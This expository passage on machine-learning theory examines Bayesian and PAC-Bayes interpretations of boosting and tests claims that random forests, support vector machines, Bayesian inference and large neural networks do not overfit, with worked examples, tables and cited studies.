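The CatBoost library includes this sampler. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses it as a baseline, alongside another CatBoost routine that approximates posterior samples by adding noise to the gradients.

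Other recent work measures the uncertainty of boosting without a prior. In *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) modified the algorithm so that its predictions follow a central limit theorem, meaning that they are approximately normally distributed over repeated samples. They used this result to build confidence intervals and to test whether a predictor matters. *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* (2026) studies the same kind of normal variation for gradient boosting with infinitesimally small steps. Such confidence intervals are frequentist, whereas the spread of the Gaussian-process samples is a Bayesian measure of uncertainty.

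### A prior on AdaBoost's votes

All of these results concern squared error. For classification, Lorbert, Blei and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Boosting Model*, assumed that the labels follow a logistic regression on the base classifiers and put a prior on each vote. Schapire was one of the co-authors. They added one base classifier at a time and looked for the peak of the posterior for its vote. The peak has no closed formula, so they replaced each term $\ln(1+e^z)$ by $e^z$, which turns the logistic loss into the exponential one. The vote is then

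$$\alpha = \tfrac12\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)+1/Z}{\varepsilon+1/Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{-y_iF(x_i)} .$$

Without the two $1/Z$ terms, this is AdaBoost's vote. The prior acts like two extra training examples, each with a score of zero. The new base classifier always classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly.

With a weighted error of 0.3, AdaBoost's vote is 0.42 regardless of the summed loss $Z$. The formula with the prior also gives 0.42 when $Z$ is 1,000, but only 0.13 when $Z$ is 1 and 0.02 when it is 0.1. Once $Z$ falls below 1, every training example is classified correctly. The prior therefore hardly affects the early rounds, but it greatly shrinks the votes in the rounds after a perfect fit, whose benefit made AdaBoost famous.

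The model gives only limited support to a Bayesian reading of AdaBoost. The familiar formula appears only after the approximation, and each round starts a new model with a new prior, so the full run is not inference in a single model. The complete algorithm, which also estimates how many labels are noise, classified about as well as AdaBoost on two text data sets. Both failed on Long and Servedio's construction, though the Bayesian version did report a low signal-to-noise ratio.

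*Boosting as a Product of Experts* (2012) instead multiplies the probabilities that the base classifiers give to each label. The resulting algorithm is similar to AdaBoost, but again only under particular assumptions about those probabilities.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A prior can also appear in a guarantee that holds whether or not anyone believes it. David McAllester proved the first such results, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, in the late 1990s. Choose a distribution $P$ over base classifiers before seeing the data. After seeing them, choose any other distribution $Q$, for instance AdaBoost's vote shares. In a common version of the bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

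$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\text{population error of } h\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\text{training error of } h\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$.

Researchers call $P$ the prior and $Q$ the posterior, but $Q$ does not have to come from Bayes' rule. The bound is a frequentist statement that holds for every population. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound's penalty larger, whereas it would make a Bayesian conclusion wrong.

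The bound concerns a classifier that picks one voter at random for each new case. It is of little use for boosting, because the individual voters are poor. When a weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the voters by weight are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the voters' average error. If that average is 30%, the guarantee is only that the vote's error is at most 60%.

The proof of the 1998 margin theorem suggests the remedy of drawing $N$ voters from the vote and averaging them. John Langford, Matthias Seeger and Nimrod Megiddo combined this idea with PAC-Bayes in 2001. Their version replaces the margin proof's term for counting all possible averages, $N\ln|\mathcal{H}|$, with $N\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. If $P$ gives equal weight to a million base classifiers and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the two terms are equal. If $Q$ spreads its weight equally over a thousand of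 them, the new term is half the old one. In the earlier example with 10,000 training examples and 106 draws, that would lower the term's contribution to the bound from 0.27 to 0.19.

The bound gives a better guarantee for a vote that spreads its weight over many classifiers than for one with the same margins that relies on a few. This may be relevant to Martinez and Gray's experiments, in which reweighting raised the margins but left most trees with no weight. But the bound is still loose, and it does not show that the loss of spread caused the additional errors in those experiments.

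### Where the Bayesian reading stops

The exponential loss is not the negative logarithm of a probability for the labels. If it were, a score of $F$ would give the label $+1$ a probability of $\exp(-e^{-F})$ and the label $-1$ a probability of $\exp(-e^{F})$, and the two would add up to one. They add up to 0.74 at a score of 0, 0.76 at 1 and 0.95 at 3. Dividing each by their sum would give proper probabilities but change the loss. The logistic loss does correspond to proper probabilities, so LogitBoost, unlike AdaBoost, has a likelihood to which one could add a prior. Bühlmann and Hothorn use a frequentist argument to justify turning boosting scores into probabilities: suitably stopped boosting is consistent.

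AdaBoost's votes are not posterior probabilities either. Suppose someone believes that exactly one of two base classifiers describes the labels, apart from independent errors at a rate of 30%. On 1,000 examples, one classifier makes 300 mistakes and the other 310. Bayes' rule favours the first by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so averaging over the posterior would give the second almost no weight. AdaBoost gives base classifiers with weighted errors of 0.30 and 0.31 nearly equal votes, 0.42 and 0.40. The posterior weights are the probabilities that each classifier is the right one, while AdaBoost's votes are coefficients in a sum to which every classifier contributes. BART, a Bayesian method, also builds a sum, but its posterior is over whole sums of trees.

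A large enough family of priors will contain a match for almost any fit. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) shows that, after rescaling, a boosted sum is one possible configuration of its mixture of trees. The prior therefore allows the boosted sum, but this does not show that the sum has high posterior probability, or that boosting would find the sums that do.

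Even when a boosting fit exactly equals a posterior mean, the match alone explains little about why the fit predicts well. In the two-direction example, the fits at round 2 and round 1,000 are each the posterior mean under its own Gaussian prior. The round-2 fit predicts better because its prior happens to resemble the true signal, and choosing a prior to match the algorithm gives no reason to expect that resemblance. For AdaBoost with large trees, nobody has identified a prior under which a thousand rounds give the posterior mean, so the assumptions about the data implicit in such a run remain unknown.

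## Similar claims about other methods

People have also said that random forests, support vector machines, Bayesian inference and large neural networks do not overfit. Each claim is based on something true, but it holds only under a condition that people tended to leave out when they repeated it.

### Random forests

Breiman (2001) wrote in *Random Forests* that forests "always converge so that overfitting is not a problem". A blog post, *Can Random Forests overfit?* (2022), quotes him as saying more bluntly, "You can run as many trees as you want."

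Breiman's theorem assumes a fixed training set, so each tree depends only on its own random choices, and the trees are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, as trees are added, the share that classify a given email as spam converges to the probability that a single random tree does so. The forest's predictions and its error on new cases therefore converge too. AdaBoost has no such theorem because each of its trees depends on the earlier ones.

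The theorem does not imply that every added tree helps. If a random tree has a 60% chance of classifying a particular email as spam, a forest of 11 trees does so about 75% of the time and a forest of 101 trees about 98% of the time. If the email is not spam, the extra trees make the mistake more likely. Test error can therefore rise somewhat as it approaches its limit.

Nor does the theorem make the limit low. Breiman bounded it by

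$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2},$$

where the strength $s$ is the average margin of an infinitely large forest, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two trees, meaning how strongly they tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. With a strength of 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 30%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 90%. The number of trees does not appear, but weak trees or similar trees can leave the limit high.

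Segal (2004), in *Machine Learning Benchmarks and Random Forest Regression*, repeated the claim that convergence means forests "do not overfit", and then examined tree depth, which that argument does not address. Breiman grew his trees to full depth. Segal found that on nearly all the benchmark data sets he examined, including Breiman's, even a single tree did not get worse as it grew, so those data sets were unlikely to reveal any harm from deep trees.

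Segal therefore chose two problems on which large trees do overfit. In a simulation with 200 cases, five predictors mattered and 505 did not. The lowest possible squared error was 1. A forest with default settings had an error of 11.62, worse than the 10.11 of a single pruned tree. Considering all 510 predictors at every split, which turns the forest into bagging, reduced the error to 9.47. Smaller trees made no consistent difference, so this failure came mainly from considering too few predictors at each split.

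The second problem was to use 282 positions in HIV proteins to predict how well samples of the virus replicate. With 336 samples, the default forest had an error of 608.2. Limiting each tree to five splits lowered the error to 575.6, which only matched that of a pruned tree with a single split. Segal attributed the forest's poor performance to strong correlations between the positions, which make the trees alike.

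The HIV forest overfits if one measures complexity by tree size, since larger trees gave higher test error. Growing more trees of the same size would not have fixed this. Limiting tree depth regularises a forest, and shallow trees tend to do better when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This distance is also called a margin, although it is not a share of votes. To get a curved boundary, the user replaces the measurements with a longer list of features, such as all their products up to some degree. A kernel function computes the inner products the method needs without listing the features. For example, a tenth-degree polynomial kernel on ten measurements corresponds to 184,756 features.

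Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write in their textbook that some early papers claimed kernels allow one to "finesse the curse of dimensionality", and they call this claim untrue. The curse is that the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of measurements per example.

A bound partly supported the claim. If all the training examples lie in a ball of radius $R$, and the boundary is at least $M$ away from each of them, the relevant VC dimension is at most $R^2/M^2$. With $R=1$ and $M=0.1$, it is at most 100, however many features there are. For a machine that fits all of its 10,000 training examples, the textbook's version of Vapnik's bound then guarantees an error below about 25%, at 95% confidence, but with 1,000 examples it guarantees nothing. According to the textbook, the derivation is not strictly valid, because the ball's position depends on the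 data.

The formula does not include the number of features, but $R$ and $M$ can both depend on it. Each standardised measurement adds about 1 to an example's average squared length. Adding six irrelevant measurements to four useful ones multiplies the typical squared length by about 2.5 but does little to separate the classes. The margin bound for boosting can likewise depend on the number of rounds, because the margins change from round to round.

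Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman tested the claim with a simulation. One class had four independent, normally distributed measurements. The other had the same distribution but included only points whose squared measurements summed to between 9 and 16, so it surrounded most of the first class like the skin of an orange. They trained on 100 examples of each class, tested on 1,000 and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Then they added six measurements that were only noise.

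| Method | Test error, four measurements | Test error, six noise measurements added |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Support vector machine, degree 2 | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| Support vector machine, degree 5 | 18.0% | 37.0% |
| Support vector machine, degree 10 | 23.0% | 43.4% |
| BRUTO, a sum of one-measurement curves | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| MARS, with interactions of any order | 15.6% | 17.3% |
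| Lowest possible error | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The degree-2 kernel suits this problem because the best boundary is a second-degree surface. Its error still nearly doubled, even though the textbook chose each support vector machine's cost parameter, which controls how closely it fits the training data, by looking at the test error. The kernel gives equal weight to all products of two different measurements, so it cannot concentrate on the four measurements that matter. BRUTO and MARS can drop useless measurements, and their error rose by less than two percentage points. BRUTO also benefits because it fits a sum of functions of single measurements, and the equation of a sphere has that form.

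In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) used the activity of 6,033 genes to tell 52 men with prostate cancer from 50 without it, training each method on half of the men and testing it on the other 51. A random forest made one mistake, boosting two, a neural network seven or eight, and a support vector machine eleven. One small test set is not enough to rank the methods in general, but a method that had escaped the curse of dimensionality should have done well on data with far more measurements than cases.

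In the boosting run from the same example, training error reached zero at round 86 and test error improved somewhat afterwards, which is the pattern that made AdaBoost famous. But Efron, who ran it for 400 rounds, judged that stopping at round 200 would have been better.

### Bayesian inference

Ma's *Bayesian Learning and Overfitting* (2017) quotes Radford Neal's argument that, for a Bayesian, the risk of overfitting is "not a good reason to limit complexity". Neal accepted that complex models overfit when one picks the single best-fitting set of parameters. A Bayesian instead averages over all possible sets of parameters, and chooses the model and prior before seeing the data. Neal argued that a model and prior that are right for a thousand observations are also right for ten.

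Lecture notes from Edinburgh, which Yao quotes in *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* (2023), make a stronger claim: "Fully Bayesian procedures can't suffer from 'overfitting', because parameters aren't fitted". The notes also warn that predictions can depend heavily on the model and the prior.

In a 2018 blog post, *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem*, the statistician Andrew Gelman supplied the missing condition. He wrote that Bayesian inference avoids overfitting by design "if the evaluation is performed by averaging over the prior distribution". Suppose the true parameter is drawn at random from the prior and the data come from the assumed model. Then, for any data set, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error. It therefore also has the lowest error averaged over all data sets, and no simpler model or early stopping can improve on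 it.

In the earlier example, with a prior variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is three quarters of each measurement. If the true effects come from that prior, the average squared error is 0.75, compared with 1 for using the whole measurement and 3 for ignoring it. If the true effects instead have a variance of only 0.1, the posterior mean has an average squared error of 0.57, while ignoring the measurement gives 0.1. The Bayesian calculation is correct in both cases, but in the second it fits mostly noise because the prior is far too wide.

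A reader of Gelman's post commented that people who use Gaussian processes often tune the covariance function by maximising its fit to the data, instead of averaging over its possible settings. Neal's argument does not apply to the part of the model that they tune this way.

### Yao's inequality

Yao answered the lecture notes with an equally strong claim. According to the full title of his post, Bayes is guaranteed to overfit "for any model, any prior, and every data point".

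Suppose the observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are independent given the parameter $\theta$. Leave out $y_i$, and let $\mathbb{E}_{-i}$ and $\mathrm{Var}_{-i}$ be the average and variance over the posterior from the remaining data. Write $a(\theta) = p(y_i\mid\theta)$ for the density that each parameter value gives to the omitted observation. The model's predictive density for it is then

$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{-i}[a].$$

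When $y_i$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each $\theta$ by $a(\theta)/\mathbb{E}_{-i}[a]$. Averaging $a$ with the new weights gives the density the model now assigns to a fresh observation with the same value:

$$p(y_i \mid y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{-i}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{-i}[a]} = \mathbb{E}_{-i}[a] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{-i}(a)}{\mathbb{E}_{-i}[a]} \;\ge\; p(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

Conditioning on an observation never lowers its predictive density, because a variance cannot be negative. Yao proves the same inequality by showing that the densities with and without the observation are the arithmetic and harmonic means of the same numbers.

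For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally probable given the other data. Under the first, 90% of emails are spam, and under the second, 50%. The predicted probability of spam is 0.7. If the next email is spam, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.64, and the predicted probability of spam rises to 0.757.

Gelman pointed out that "guaranteed" is slightly too strong. If the model has no unknown parameters, or if they do not affect a particular observation, the variance is zero and the two densities are equal. Otherwise, the model scores better on the data used to fit it than it would have if those data had been left out.

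Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the definition. In a postscript, Yao distinguished a gap between training and test performance from a complicated model predicting worse than a simpler one. He had meant only the gap, and suggested it would be more accurate to say that Bayesian prediction always has one. His inequality therefore concerns the first sense of overfitting used for boosting, and does not imply that test error rises or that the model has fitted too much noise.

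Gelman responded that, under Yao's definition, all fitting is overfitting. The point of fitting is to move predictions towards the data. Yao's analysis supports this objection. He considered procedures that raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives Bayes' rule and very large values give the single best-fitting parameter. The gap disappears when $\alpha = 0$, but then the procedure ignores the data and returns the prior.

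Gelman was more interested in the size of the gap. With one normal measurement, a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, averaging over the posterior halves the gap in log predictive density.

| Prediction | Score on the observed value | Expected score on a new value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting parameter alone | −0.92 | −1.92 | 1.0 |
| Average over the posterior | −1.27 | −1.77 | 0.5 |

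The Bayesian prediction fits the observed value less closely but predicts the new one better. Calling this guaranteed overfitting is misleading, because the prediction has improved. The inequality is still a useful warning against taking the Edinburgh notes literally. A Bayesian can fit the model to all the data, but needs held-out cases, or a correction for the gap, to judge how well the model predicts.

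### Large neural networks

For neural networks, the claim is often phrased as a question. One example is a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, "Technical Perspective: Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?" It accompanies *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an update of a 2017 paper. Recht, the critic of the bias-variance picture, co-wrote the 2021 paper.

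In the 2017 experiments, Zhang and his co-authors replaced the labels of 50,000 small training images with random ones. Standard image-recognition networks still fitted practically all the random labels. With ten classes and random labels, any classifier is wrong on 90% of new cases, so the networks had an unavoidable gap of 90 points between training and test error. The experiment mattered mostly because it undermined existing explanations of why such networks work on new cases. A class that can fit random labels has nearly the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so bounds based on that complexity guarantee nothing, even when the same networks learn real labels and predict well.

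Double descent is a second puzzle. As the number of parameters grows, test error falls, then rises until the model can just fit every training label, and may then fall again. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) credits the observation to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues.

The second fall also occurs in linear regression. Suppose one fits 100 responses of pure noise using $p$ independent normal features, and chooses the coefficients with the smallest L2 norm when several fits are perfect. The expected excess error is the noise variance multiplied by $p/(99-p)$ for fewer than 99 features and by $100/(p-101)$ for more than 101.

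| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error, in units of the noise variance | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

Near 100 features, there is only about one way to fit all the responses, and it needs huge coefficients. With 1,000 features there are many ways, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise over many features, so each contributes little error. (With a real signal, error would also fall at first, as the model gained useful features.) So making a model larger can raise its test error, and the claim about networks applies to sizes well beyond the peak.

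Small networks can overfit. In another simulation in the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, with 100 training examples, test error rose as they added hidden units. The rise disappeared when they penalised large weights strongly enough. Efron's cancer example, in which the network had 780,736 parameters, shows that size alone does not guarantee good predictions.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that about 95% of double descent is understood. It treats the remaining question of when fitting noise does little harm as open beyond least squares.

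### Does existing theory explain the networks?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that explaining these results "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, but points to PAC-Bayes bounds and a simpler relative, which depend on a prior and not on the size of the class. In the simpler bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ with prior weight $P(h)$ satisfies

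$$\text{population error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} .$$

If $h$ compresses to $C$ bits, one can choose the prior so that $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. This bound depends on the length of the compressed description, not on the number of parameters.

This bound separates the two cases that Rademacher complexity fails to distinguish. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a penalty of 0.24. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels almost certainly needs at least 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. Its penalty is above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. But the compression has to be severe, since the penalty is already about 0.75 at 10,000 bytes and over 20 at ten megabytes. Wilson reports that researchers have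 obtained informative bounds of this type even for models with billions of parameters.

He advises using a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. One example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. On three simulated problems of different complexity, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size. A degree-150 version could follow simple patterns and also fit pure noise perfectly. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that makes large coefficients on high powers unlikely.

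The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* takes the opposing view, calling the random-label results and later work by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter "genuinely damning" for older approaches, including PAC-Bayes. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which networks predict well, but a bound that must hold for every network that training is likely to produce guarantees almost nothing. An earlier post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, uses the random-label experiments to argue against classical theory, but admits that its title exaggerates.

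Wilson is right that fitting random labels does not refute every older bound, as the calculation with compressed networks shows. His critics make the stronger argument about causes, because the bound applies once training has found a compressible network but does not explain why training finds one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that VC theory correctly describes what one can learn without assumptions about the population, but that worst-case bounds do not explain why training selects some perfect fits over others.

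Experiments disagree about whether neural networks prefer simple solutions because of their design or because of gradient descent, the usual training method. One test draws network weights at random until a set fits the training data. If these networks predict as well as trained ones, the preference comes from the design. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), one group found that the random and trained networks predicted about equally well, while Peleg and Hein found that the random ones did worse. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks helped gradient descent but not random drawing.

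### The claims compared

The forest and Bayesian claims each rest on a theorem with a definite condition, so their limits are easy to state. The claims about boosting and neural networks began as observations on test data, and researchers still disagree about which conditions produced those results.

| Method | Claim | What is true | Condition people dropped | What limited the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
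| Random forests | "overfitting is not a problem" | Test error converges as one adds trees | Only the number of trees changes | Segal's forests, which did worse than or no better than one pruned tree |
| Support vector machines | Kernels "finesse the curse of dimensionality" | A margin bound need not contain the number of features | Extra features leave the radius and margin unchanged | The simulation in which six noise measurements raised error from 7.8% to 15.2% |
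| Bayesian inference | It "can't suffer from 'overfitting'" | The posterior mean has the lowest squared error on average over the prior | The true parameters follow the prior | Gelman's qualification and, for the train-test gap, Yao's inequality |
| Large neural networks | They do not overfit | Very large networks often predict well after fitting every label | The labels are mostly real, and the network is well past the double-descent peak | Random labels and double descent, though the cause of the good predictions is unsettled |
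| Boosting | It "almost never overfits the data" | Test error often keeps falling or stays flat for many rounds | One counts wrong labels, over a finite run, on data like the early benchmarks | Jiang's theorem and Bickel and Ritov's circles, though nobody has measured how often it fails |
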